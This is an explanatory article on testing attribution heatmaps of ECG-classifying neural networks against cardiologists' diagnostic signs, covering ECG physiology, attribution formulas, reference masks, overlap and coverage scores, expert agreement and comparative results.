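# Testing saliency explanations against cardiologists' diagnostic signs, and whether the test carries over to language models

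## Background: the electrocardiogram, the classifier and the heatmap

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that a machine-learning model supposedly relied on for a particular output. An attribution method, also called a saliency method, produces the map by scoring the importance of each part of the input, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the input. The hot spots are groups of pixels in a photograph, or moments in the heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

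For most inputs, nobody can say beforehand where a heatmap's hot spots should fall, so people tend to judge the map by whether it looks sensible. The ECG is a rare exception, because cardiologists have written down which part of the heartbeat carries the evidence for each disease, and researchers can score a map against that standard. A high score means that the map highlights the same part cardiologists would, but it doesn't show that the model used that part. Checking a map is harder still for language models, because on most of their tasks no profession has agreed where the evidence lies.

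### The electrocardiogram

An ECG machine measures voltages between points on the skin and plots them against time. For the standard recording, a technician attaches ten electrodes, one to each limb and six across the chest. The machine derives twelve traces from them, called leads, and each lead records the same heartbeat from a different angle. The six limb leads are I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF. The six chest leads, V1 to V6, run from just right of the breastbone to the left side of the chest, so V1 and V2 are nearest the right side of the heart and V5 and V6 are nearest the left.

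The shape of the trace follows the path of the electrical impulse through the heart. *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, by Mehari, Sundar and colleagues, describes this path stage by stage. Pacemaker cells in the right atrium, one of the two upper chambers, start the impulse. It spreads across both atria, producing a small bump called the P wave. The atrioventricular (AV) node, which connects the atria to the lower chambers, then delays the impulse. The impulse next travels down fast-conducting tissue that splits into right and left bundle branches, and activates the two ventricles, the large pumping chambers. Their activation produces the QRS complex, which consists of a downward Q, a tall upward R and a downward S, though not all three appear in every lead. When the ventricular cells recover, they produce the broader T wave.

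Two stretches between these waves matter as much as the waves. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). The ST segment runs from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, this segment is normally almost flat because the ventricular cells are all at similar voltages then, so the electrodes detect little difference.

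Voltage varies greatly over a heartbeat. The ventricles have far more muscle than the atria, so the R peak is usually much higher than the rest of the trace, including the T wave, which is the next highest. The P wave is low, and the rest of the PR interval and the ST segment lie close to the zero line. Cardiologists look at both high-voltage and low-voltage regions, depending on the disease.

### The signs of four conditions

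Four conditions recur in the studies of ECG heatmaps. Each has a diagnostic sign, meaning a feature of the recording that clinical guidelines associate with the condition.

| Condition | Diagnostic sign | Part of the beat | Voltage there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block | PR interval longer than 200 ms | PR interval | Low |
| Myocardial ischemia | ST segment raised above or pushed below the zero line | ST segment, mostly in V1–V6 | Low |
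| Right bundle branch block | QRS of 120 ms or more, with an "M" shape in V1–V2 | QRS complex | High |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS of 120 ms or more, with a broad, notched R wave in V5–V6 | QRS complex | High |

First-degree atrioventricular block is the simplest. The impulse takes too long to get from the atria to the ventricles, but it always arrives. Kusumoto, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2019) remark in *2018 ACC/AHA/HRS guideline on the evaluation and management of patients with bradycardia* that "delay" would be more accurate, since no beat is blocked. The sign is a long PR interval, measured between its two ends, and no single point within it need look abnormal.

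Myocardial ischemia is a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, usually from narrowed or blocked coronary arteries. The affected muscle produces what cardiologists call an injury current, which shifts the ST segment up or down in the leads nearest to it. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution methods on AV block, ischemia and the two bundle branch blocks. It gives the chest leads, V1 to V6, as the usual place to look for the shift.

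In a bundle branch block, one of the two branches conducts late or not at all. If the right branch fails, the impulse reaches the right ventricle only from the left ventricle, through ordinary muscle, which conducts more slowly. The ventricles then discharge one after the other, so the QRS complex widens. The late discharge on the right adds a second upward peak in V1 and V2, which produces the "M", and a broad S wave on the opposite side, in leads I and V6. A left bundle branch block is roughly the mirror image, with a broad R wave, notched or slurred, in the left-sided leads (I, aVL, V5 and V6) and a deep S wave in V1 and V2.

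Some of these definitions are less precise than others. Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, advise treating any adult QRS complex longer than 110 ms as abnormal, yet they also cite a sample of 725 normal men whose QRS durations ranged from 74 to 114 ms. A QRS between 110 and 119 ms with the right shape counts as an incomplete block, and Gumpfer and colleagues pooled complete and incomplete blocks under one label. The number of features to check also varies. Working from a German ECG textbook, Mehari and colleagues listed one feature for first-degree AV block, seven for right bundle branch block and fourteen for left bundle branch block. The guideline criteria for left bundle branch block also include features outside the QRS complex, namely ST segments and T waves that usually point in the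 opposite direction to it. The location of the sign is therefore clear for the PR interval but somewhat less clear for left bundle branch block.

### From recording to probability

A computer stores an ECG as a grid of numbers. A ten-second recording with twelve leads, each measured 500 times per second, holds 60,000 of them. The classifiers in these studies are convolutional neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. They turn the grid into a single probability, such as the probability that the recording shows AV block.

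Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained a typical network in *Signal or noise?*. Its input is a single representative heartbeat in eight leads (the four omitted leads are arithmetic combinations of I and II). The first layer slides many small filters along the beat. At each position, a filter takes seven consecutive time points from all eight leads, about 14 ms of signal, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative sums to zero. One filter might come to respond to steep upstrokes, another to flat stretches. Each filter's output, called a channel, becomes part of the input to the next layer.

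The network has 22 such layers. Every second layer halves the resolution in time and doubles the number of channels, so later layers combine information from longer stretches of the beat. The network then produces a single score S, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−S)) converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Arends and colleagues trained ten yes-or-no classifiers for each of nine diagnoses, each from different random starting weights, for a total of 90 networks.

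Training adjusts the network's weights until its probabilities fit the labels on many recordings. Each label applies to a whole recording. Nothing in training defines a PR interval or marks where it is, and any pattern that predicts the label works equally well.

Networks trained in this way perform well. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the network scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Arends and colleagues report averages above 0.95 for all nine diagnoses. Gumpfer and colleagues trained four networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings, and reached 0.93 to 0.99. These figures measure how often the network ranks patients correctly, but not what it bases the ranking on, which attribution methods are meant to show.

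### How attribution methods compute a map

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the input values, one for each lead and time point, and let S be the network's score for the condition. Most of the common methods start from the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Here, gᵢ(x) denotes this derivative at the recording x, and Rᵢ denotes the importance that a method assigns to input i.

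The plain gradient takes the size of the derivative and stops there:

Rᵢ = |gᵢ(x)|

An input ranks high on this map if a tiny change to it would move the classifier's score a lot. Many papers call the map "saliency". It doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower the score, so it cannot separate evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

Derivatives of deep networks jump about from one point to the next, and plain-gradient maps are correspondingly speckled. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the recording, adds a different dose of random noise εⱼ to each, and averages the maps:

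Rᵢ = (1/n) · Σⱼ |gᵢ(x + εⱼ)|

What survives the averaging is sensitivity that holds in the neighbourhood of the recording as well as at one exact point.

Gradient × Input multiplies the signed derivative by the value of the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · gᵢ(x)

An input now ranks high only if the score is sensitive to it and its own value is fairly large. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method's inventors proposed it to make maps sharper, but argues that the multiplication has a deeper justification, which the worked example below illustrates.

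Integrated Gradients needs a second recording for comparison, a baseline b, which users often set to zero everywhere; for an ECG that is a flat line. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real recording and averages the derivative on the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

When a feature has already pushed the score as high as it will go, the derivative at the recording is close to zero, so the plain gradient misses the feature. The average gradient still captures it, because the path from the baseline passes through the region where the feature raised the score. Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness, which means that the importances of all the inputs add up exactly to S(x) − S(b), the difference between the score for the recording and the score for the baseline.

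Grad-CAM works further inside the network. It takes the channels of a late convolutional layer, writes Aₖ(t) for the activity of channel k at time t, and weights each channel by its average derivative:

R(t) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(t)), where wₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ(t) over all t

A moment ranks high if the channels that raise the score are active then. The map is coarse because late layers have low resolution in time, and software has to stretch it to the length of the signal. If the network's first layer mixes the leads, the map also gives only one value per moment for all the leads together.

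Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each input by the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP gives the same map as Gradient × Input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, provided that a small constant in the LRP formula is negligible. Ideally, the importances of any set of inputs would add up to the change in score when those inputs are set to zero. Ancona and colleagues also proved that none of the methods they studied, which include Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP, achieves this for sets of every size unless the model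 behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot record how inputs act in combination.

### Two methods, one model, opposite rankings

A linear model is the one case where every step is open to view, and even there two methods can disagree. Ancona and colleagues use an investor with two holdings, x₁ and x₂, whose capital C after ten years is

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The derivatives are the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, so the plain gradient scores the second holding about ten times higher than the first, whatever the amounts invested. If the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first holding and 1,000 into the second, Gradient × Input reverses the order, giving 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 for the first and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 for the second. SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the plain gradient here because the derivative is the same everywhere. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline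 gives the same scores as Gradient × Input.

Both rankings are correct. The plain gradient shows where the investor's next dollar would earn most, and Gradient × Input shows where the 115,000 dollars came from. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global, and think people usually want the global kind from an explanation.

In an electrocardiogram, an R peak corresponds to the large holding and a point on the ST segment to the small one, and here the flip is a practical problem. Gradient × Input assigns almost no relevance to a point near the zero line, however sensitive the network is to it. This is the main reason methods with an input factor tend to highlight points far from the zero line. Two maps of the same network can also differ without either containing an error, so anyone who calls a map wrong has to say which of the two questions it was supposed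 to answer.

### Agreement and faithfulness

A heatmap can be compared with the sign a cardiologist uses or with what the model actually uses. Agreement, which much of the literature calls plausibility, is the extent to which the map highlights what the cardiologist would point to. Faithfulness is the extent to which the map reflects what the model computes and relies on.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of this distinction, writing about language-processing systems and using two terms from earlier work. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Agreement with a written clinical sign is narrower than being convincing and easier to measure, but it still concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the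 explanation is judged against human opinion about the disease.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system in which a separate component, trained on reasons that people wrote, generates reasons for the model's decisions. Its output will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model reached the decision. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case when the stakes are high. They imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the actual basis of the prediction.

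Agreement is easy to observe by comparing the map with the sign. Nobody can look up what a network with millions of weights "uses", so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by altering the input or scrambling the weights. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model somewhere, and it is too easy to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

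The remaining relation, between the expert's sign and what the model uses, matters most to a hospital, which needs to know whether the network detects AV block from the PR interval or from something else that happened to correlate with the label. A heatmap can help answer that only to the extent that it is faithful, and its agreement with the expert's sign does not establish that. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided correct answers in any test of faithfulness, because such answers reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do. A cardiologist's marking of the PR interval is such an answer. Gumpfer and colleagues accordingly present their scores as a measure of clinical plausibility and make no claim about how closely any method tracks the network's internal computation.

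## Turning diagnostic signs into a reference and scoring a map against it

To score a heatmap against a diagnostic sign, researchers first convert the sign into a form a computer can compare with the map. This is usually a reference mask, a row of ones and zeros with a 1 for each moment that belongs to the sign. They then choose which recordings to use, which parts of each map to compare with the mask, and which formula to compare them with. These choices all affect the score, so the same map can pass one test and fail another.

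### Where the reference comes from

The reference that takes the least work is a single mask for each condition, because once the masks exist, nobody has to annotate individual recordings. Two board-certified cardiologists specified the masks that Gumpfer and colleagues used, and the team checked them against the median heartbeat in its test recordings. Software stretches or squeezes every heartbeat to 500 time steps, so a fixed range of steps covers roughly the same part of every beat. The mask for AV block covers the PR interval, the ischemia mask covers the ST segment, and one mask over the QRS complex serves both bundle branch blocks.

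The masks are less detailed than the diagnostic signs. The same mask applies to all twelve leads, so a map that put all its importance on the QRS complex in lead aVF would get a perfect score for right bundle branch block, even though cardiologists look for the "M" shape in V1 and V2. The masks also don't encode shape, so a map with one spike on the R peak scores as high as one that follows the notches of the whole complex. For left bundle branch block, importance on the ST segment or the T wave lowers the score, although the guideline criteria include both.

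A fixed mask also fits individual patients loosely. A PR interval of 220 ms takes up 22% of the beat at 60 beats per minute and 33% at 90. The masks may be wide for this reason, and Gumpfer and colleagues' results for random maps indicate how wide. A random map spreads its importance evenly, so the share that falls inside a mask equals the mask's share of the beat. That share was 34.0% for the PR interval, 38.1% for the ST segment and 31.9% for the QRS complex. These add up to 104% even without the T wave, so the masks must overlap. Since the segments themselves don't overlap, at least some masks must extend beyond the segment they are named after.

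A program can instead build a separate mask for each recording. *IECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this to train a network to attend to the right places. A segmentation network finds the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves. The program measures the intervals between them and flags any that exceed a clinical threshold, such as a PR interval longer than 200 ms. It then looks up the criteria for the recording's diagnosis in an online ECG library and discards the flagged intervals that don't match. The program can also mark missing features. In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver and produce no proper P waves, so the program marks the gap before the QRS complex where a P wave should have been.

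These masks are specific to each patient, but they include any mistakes the segmentation network makes, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may miss rare conditions and signs that depend on age or sex. When they scored the trained network's attention against cardiologists' markings, the area under the ROC curve was 75.55%. This is the probability that a random moment inside the cardiologists' marking gets a higher value than a random moment outside it, so 50% is chance. Because the score measures the network's attention rather than the masks, it is only indirect evidence of how well the rule-based masks match the cardiologists' markings.

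Hand markings come closest to what a cardiologist would point to, but they are the most expensive to produce. The largest set in these studies comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-scale Cross-restoration Framework for Electrocardiogram Anomaly Detection*. Two experienced cardiologists annotated 400 PTB-XL recordings point by point, covering 22 types of abnormality. According to Nguyen and colleagues, only 190 of the 400 are abnormal and carry markings. Many patients also have more than one diagnosis. *Multi-scale Masked Autoencoder for Electrocardiogram Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists between two and five diagnoses for each of six recordings from this set. One patient has a right bundle branch block, a first-degree AV block, a block in part of the left bundle branch and an enlarged right ventricle. If a marking covers all the abnormal stretches together, it cannot show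 whether a map for AV block highlights the PR interval or the evidence for a different diagnosis.

*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) used only 20 recordings, half of them normal, but followed a stricter protocol. Two experts, who saw neither the original diagnosis nor the network's prediction, wrote down their own diagnosis and the segments that supported it. They marked time in windows of at least 25 ms during the first 150 ms, which contain the QRS complex, and at least 50 ms after that. The researchers extended any single marked point by 10 ms on either side. They scored maps only in the leads that the expert had named, which is information a guideline mask lacks. However, they had cut each recording to 400 ms around the QRS complex and T wave, so the reference cannot include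 the PR interval. It is also unclear what an expert should mark in the normal recordings, since a cardiologist has to look over the entire beat to call it normal.

Some collections already have a label for each heartbeat, and those labels can serve as a reference without further annotation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses Icentia11K, a public single-lead collection with 2 billion labeled beats from 11,000 patients. Its network classifies stretches of about eight seconds by whether they contain a premature beat, one that starts too early because of a stray impulse in the atria or ventricles. The mask covers every premature beat from the midpoint between its R peak and the previous one to the midpoint between its R peak and the next. This tests whether a map finds the right beat, but not the right part of the beat. It also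 requires normal beats alongside the abnormal ones. If a bundle branch block affected every beat, the mask would cover the whole recording and any map would score perfectly.

A list of named features, such as the one Mehari and colleagues took from a textbook, avoids masks. It can include "duration of the PR interval" as a single item, whereas a mask can only cover the moments between the interval's two ends. Gumpfer and colleagues encounter the same limit with heatmaps, which give each moment its own number and cannot represent a relationship between moments, such as the length of an interval or the slope of a segment. But a feature list suits a model whose inputs are measured features. For a network that reads the raw trace, someone first has to convert importance per moment into importance per feature, and there is no obvious way to do that for a duration.

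### Which recordings and which importances count

Most comparisons leave out the classifier's mistakes. Gumpfer and colleagues explain only true positives, the recordings in which the network correctly identified the condition. Suh and colleagues keep only recordings for which the network gave the right answer a probability above 90%, about 3,272 of their 4,000 test recordings with premature beats. They do this so that a low score reflects a poor attribution method rather than a poor classifier. But the restriction also removes false alarms and missed cases, where a doctor would especially want to know what the network had responded to.

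Maps of wrong predictions may not score worse. Dobiczek and colleagues kept all 20 of their recordings and also transferred the importances onto CineECG, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the path of the heart's electrical activity. There, agreement with the experts was slightly higher when the diagnoses diverged than when they matched, with Dice scores of 0.57 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence because the sample is tiny, the confidence intervals touch, and the scores on the ordinary twelve-lead signal were nearly equal, at 0.48 when the diagnoses diverged and 0.47 when they matched.

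Gumpfer and colleagues next cut two complete heartbeats out of each recording, align them and pool them. Pooling shows whether a method does something consistently or only did it once, which a single heatmap cannot show. But resampling every beat to 500 steps removes the millisecond scale, and with it the difference between a PR interval of 190 ms and one of 210 ms. Signs that involve several beats, such as an irregular rhythm, are also lost. The alignment depends on finding the R peaks in lead I, which Gumpfer and colleagues say is less reliable when a bundle branch block distorts the QRS complex.

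Pooling also hides differences between patients. If half the maps lay entirely inside the mask and the other half entirely outside, the pooled result could be the same as if every map were half inside. Beats also count unequally, because the software scales each map to a maximum of 1 before adding them up, so a diffuse map adds more to the total than a map with one sharp spike.

Finally, Gumpfer and colleagues discard all negative importance and any positive values below 0.05 after scaling. They reason that the guidelines specify where the evidence *for* a condition lies, so only importance that supports the diagnosis should count. This also removes any evidence that a method encodes as negative.

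This filter can reverse a result. SIGN, a modification that Gumpfer and several co-workers introduced in earlier research, replaces the input in a formula with its sign, +1 or −1. Gradient × SIGN is therefore the gradient multiplied by +1 or −1, so it has the same size as the plain gradient at every point. After filtering, the two maps differ only in which points remain. On ischemia, that difference raises the share of importance inside the mask from 32.8% for the plain gradient, below chance, to 52.2% for Gradient × SIGN, well above chance.

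Other teams treat negative values differently. Dobiczek and colleagues tried keeping only the positive part, taking absolute values, and rescaling the whole range from lowest to highest. On the twelve-lead signal, Integrated Gradients matched the experts best with absolute values and a SHAP variant matched them best with the other two options, so the top-ranked method depended on the processing. Suh and colleagues scored each method with both raw and absolute values and reported the better result. This shows every method at its best but makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

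### Scores based on overlap

The simplest score is the pointing game. It looks only at the single most important moment in each map and counts a hit if that moment lies inside the mask:

Accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The pointing game scores a map on a single point, so a map can score a hit by luck. When a condition's sign is a whole interval, the pointing game cannot distinguish a map that highlights the whole interval from one that highlights only part of it.

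Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, compares areas. Let A be the set of moments that the map highlights and B the set of moments inside the mask:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator counts the moments in both sets and the denominator counts the moments in at least one. The Dice score uses the same ingredients:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

For any single map, Dice equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). The two scores therefore rank maps of one recording in the same order, but Dice is higher whenever the overlap is partial. For example, an IoU of 0.50 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

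Both scores need a cutoff to decide which moments count as highlighted. Suh and colleagues highlight as many moments as the mask contains, so if the premature beats cover 400 data points, A is the 400 points with the highest importance. Dobiczek and colleagues try every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one with the highest Dice score. They also choose the attribution method and the treatment of negative values by Dice score, using the same 20 recordings on which they report results.

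Tuning the threshold this way guarantees a minimum score. At a threshold of zero, the map highlights everything, so if the experts marked a fraction m of the signal, the Dice score is 2m / (1 + m). If m is 30%, a map that contains no information scores 0.46. The best score on the twelve-lead signal was 0.47, and whether that is good depends heavily on how much the experts marked. Dobiczek and colleagues partly recognize the problem, since they treat a best threshold close to zero as a sign that the map has failed to single anything out.

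Jiang and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve for their point-by-point markings. This measure needs no cutoff because it compares the ranks of marked and unmarked moments across all thresholds. It ignores the size of the differences in importance, so a map that gives marked moments only slightly more importance than unmarked ones can score as high as a map that gives them much more.

### Coverage and normalized coverage

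Coverage uses the sizes of the importances directly. It is the percentage of all positive importance that falls inside the mask:

Cov = 100 · Σ Mₜ · Rₜ⁺ / Σ Rₜ⁺

Here Mₜ is 1 if moment t lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise, and Rₜ⁺ is the positive importance at that moment. Gumpfer and colleagues compute both sums over all heartbeats, leads and moments, and then divide.

The formulas can give the same map very different scores. Suppose a beat has ten moments and the mask covers moments 6, 7 and 8. A map assigns 40% of its total saliency to moment 5, 20% each to moments 6 and 7, 15% to moment 8 and 5% to moment 9. The map fails the pointing game because its highest value, at moment 5, is outside the mask. Its top three moments are 5, 6 and 7. Two of them are inside the mask, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.50 and the Dice score is 4/6 = 0.67. Its coverage is 20 + 20 + 15 = 55%.

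Whether 55% is good depends on the size of the mask, because a random map would already put 30% inside a mask that covers three moments out of ten. Normalized coverage takes this into account:

NCov = 100 · (Cov − Cov_rand) / (100 − Cov_rand)

Cov_rand is the coverage of a random map. The result is 0% for a map at chance level and 100% for a map with all its importance inside the mask. The map in the example scores (55 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 36%. A negative value means the map places less importance on the sign than a random map would.

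Myocardial ischemia, with its low-voltage ST segment, gives the most striking real case. Random maps put 38.1% of their importance inside Gumpfer and colleagues' ischemia mask. LRP-ε, the common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, put only 4.6% there, and the version with SIGN put 63.8% there, for the same network and the same recordings:

- LRP-ε: (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = −33.5 / 61.9, or about −54%
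- LRP-ε with SIGN: (63.8 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = 25.7 / 61.9, or 41.5%

The formula for LRP-ε, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives it, explains where the difference comes from:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [wⱼₖ · aⱼ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ))] · Rₖ

Unit j sends its value aⱼ, multiplied by the weight wⱼₖ, to unit k in the next layer, and zₖ is the sum of everything k receives. The fraction is j's share of that sum, and j receives the same share of k's importance Rₖ. The constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. In the first layer, aⱼ is the voltage itself, so LRP-ε gives little importance to points near the zero line, just as Gradient × Input does. SIGN replaces this voltage with +1 or −1, so a point on the ST segment can receive as much importance as the R peak.

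### The average and the worst case

Gumpfer and colleagues summarize each method by its lowest score:

NCov_min = the smallest NCov over all the conditions tested

They argue that a hospital chooses an explanation method once and then applies it to whatever condition a patient has, so a good average score is not enough if the method fails on one condition. LRP-ε is an example. The last row of the table, derived from the formula, gives the score of a map with no importance inside the mask.

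| Normalized coverage (%) | AV block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 | 39.4 | −54.0 |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 41.5 |
| Lowest possible score | −51.5 | −61.6 | −46.8 | −46.8 | | |

The mean of 39.4% for LRP-ε counts the QRS complex twice, because the two bundle branch blocks share a mask. If the two blocks counted as one condition, the mean would fall to about 21%. A duplicate condition hardly affects the minimum.

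Adding a condition can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a method tested on ten conditions will tend to look worse than one tested on four. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that it is a worst case only over the conditions they examined. Negative scores are also not fully comparable across conditions, because the scale always ends at 100% but its lower end depends on the size of the mask. A method that avoided the sign completely would get about −62% on ischemia and −47% on a bundle branch block. When several scores are negative, the minimum therefore tends to come from the condition with the largest mask, which here is ischemia.

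### Chance, voltage and the edges of the mask

The random map provides the zero point for normalized coverage, and the other scores also need a chance baseline. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, random maps scored 18.6% in the pointing game and had an average IoU of 0.109. Premature beats take up a little under a fifth of the signal, so a random point lands in them about that often, and two random sets of that size overlap by about a tenth of their union. An IoU of 0.2 in this experiment is therefore nearly twice the chance level.

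A method could beat a random map on an ECG simply by following the voltage, so Gumpfer and colleagues add a second baseline that uses the recording itself as the map, with R = x. This baseline doesn't involve the network, so a method that scores no better has contributed nothing beyond the shape of the trace. On average the raw signal scores only slightly above chance, at 6.5%. The filter for positive values applies here too, so the map contains only the parts of the trace above the zero line. It therefore keeps a raised ST segment but drops a depressed one, although either can be a sign of ischemia.

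The position of the mask's edges is also uncertain, because a cardiologist can reasonably place the end of the QRS complex a little earlier or later. Gumpfer and colleagues repeated their analysis after moving every edge outwards or inwards by 10 and by 20 of the 500 steps, and recalculated the random baseline each time. The main pattern held with shifts of up to 10 steps. The SIGN variants stayed above chance on every condition, and most methods that multiply by the input fell below it on at least one. When the masks were widened by 20 steps, several methods that follow voltage rose above chance on every condition, because the wider masks included the tall QRS complex. LRP-ε with SIGN had the highest worst-case score at every setting.

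Twenty steps are 4% of a heartbeat, or about 32 ms at 75 beats per minute. Dobiczek and colleagues' experts marked the signal in windows of 25 and 50 ms, so the shift that reversed some of the verdicts is no larger than the precision of their marks. The conclusion that a method avoids the ST segment depends on a mask that excludes the QRS complex.

Gumpfer and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty from the choice of patients by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the test recordings. The worst-case score for LRP-ε with SIGN had a 95% confidence interval of 40.0% to 43.1%. This narrow interval indicates that different patients from the same collection would give much the same result. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about where the mask should be or which conditions to test.

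### How closely experts match one another

A saliency map can't be expected to score perfectly if two cardiologists would not mark the same places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement in *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images*, using 20 recordings from a Beijing hospital, ten with atrial fibrillation and ten without. They divided each recording into short patches and asked two experienced cardiologists to independently pick the 20 patches that mattered most for the diagnosis. On average, the two agreed on 41.8% of their choices, or between eight and nine patches out of 20. Because both cardiologists picked the same number of patches, this figure is also their Dice score, and their IoU was 27.8%.

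The network's top 20 patches overlapped with one cardiologist's by 36.0%, which is close to the human ceiling, and with the other's by 20.5%, which is only half of it. A study with a single annotator could therefore have reported either result.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement between the cardiologists to the variability of clinical judgment, but the task itself may account for part of it. In atrial fibrillation, the P waves are missing from every beat. With a limit of 20 patches, cardiologists must choose among equally good examples, so two who agree entirely on the sign can still pick different beats. For a sign that repeats, overlap between experts underestimates how far they agree about the evidence. Applying a fixed mask to every beat avoids this problem.

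Chest radiology has had a more thorough human benchmark since 2022. It covers ten findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, in 668 test X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two board-certified radiologists outlined each finding to create the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings under the same instructions and marked the single most representative point of each. The researchers scored seven attribution methods and the second group of radiologists against the same reference, and used the second group's scores as the human benchmark. The second group did have the advantage of knowing which findings were present.

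The best combination overall was Grad-CAM on a convolutional network called DenseNet121. Its IoU was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its pointing-game score was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the human level. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated outlines, and the researchers suspect this is because its maps are coarse. It produced a 14 by 14 grid of values, which software then enlarged to about 2,000 pixels wide. Accurate classification did not guarantee a good map. The network recognized pacemakers, tubes and other support devices almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve 0.969), but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

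The radiologists also scored well below a perfect IoU. Their highest average for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. In the pointing game they exceeded 0.9 on four findings, so they nearly always agreed on where those findings were, even when their outlines differed. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, partial lung collapse and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and its score on consolidation was more than double theirs. It didn't beat them on any finding in the pointing game. Its higher IoU on those two findings may be because a blurred patch overlaps well with a finding that has vague borders, while radiologists outline such a finding differently from one another.

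Gumpfer and colleagues' ECG scale has no human ceiling of this kind. A map scores the maximum, 100%, when all of its importance falls inside the mask. A cardiologist's own markings, scored the same way, could fall well short of that, particularly for left bundle branch block, whose criteria extend beyond the QRS complex.

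## What the ECG comparisons found

### Premature beats and average beats

In 2022, Suh and colleagues knew of only three earlier studies that compared attribution methods on ECGs, none of which covered more than six. They tested eleven methods, using masks over the premature beats in Icentia11K, and repeated the experiment five times with different splits of the data and newly trained networks. The networks classified about 90% of the test recordings correctly.

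Grad-CAM overlapped with the premature beats far more than the other methods did. Its average IoU was 0.48, against 0.22 for Integrated Gradients and 0.11 for random maps. Because the highlighted area and the mask are the same size in this experiment, these scores mean that roughly 65% of Grad-CAM's highest-ranked points lay inside a premature beat, compared with 37% for Integrated Gradients and 20% for random maps. LIME and KernelSHAP, which switch off parts of the signal and measure how the output changes, had done reasonably well on photographs, but here their IoU was 0.12, barely above chance.

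The gap nearly disappeared in the pointing game, where Grad-CAM scored 70.5% and Integrated Gradients scored 68.4%. Both methods usually put their highest point in the right beat, but they distribute the rest of the importance differently. Grad-CAM produces broad, smooth patches, which suit a mask that covers whole beats. Integrated Gradients produces narrow spikes, and after those in the premature beat, its next-highest points probably lie on the peaks of normal beats. The result favors Grad-CAM for finding an abnormal beat among normal ones, but it provides little evidence about finding a PR interval within a beat.

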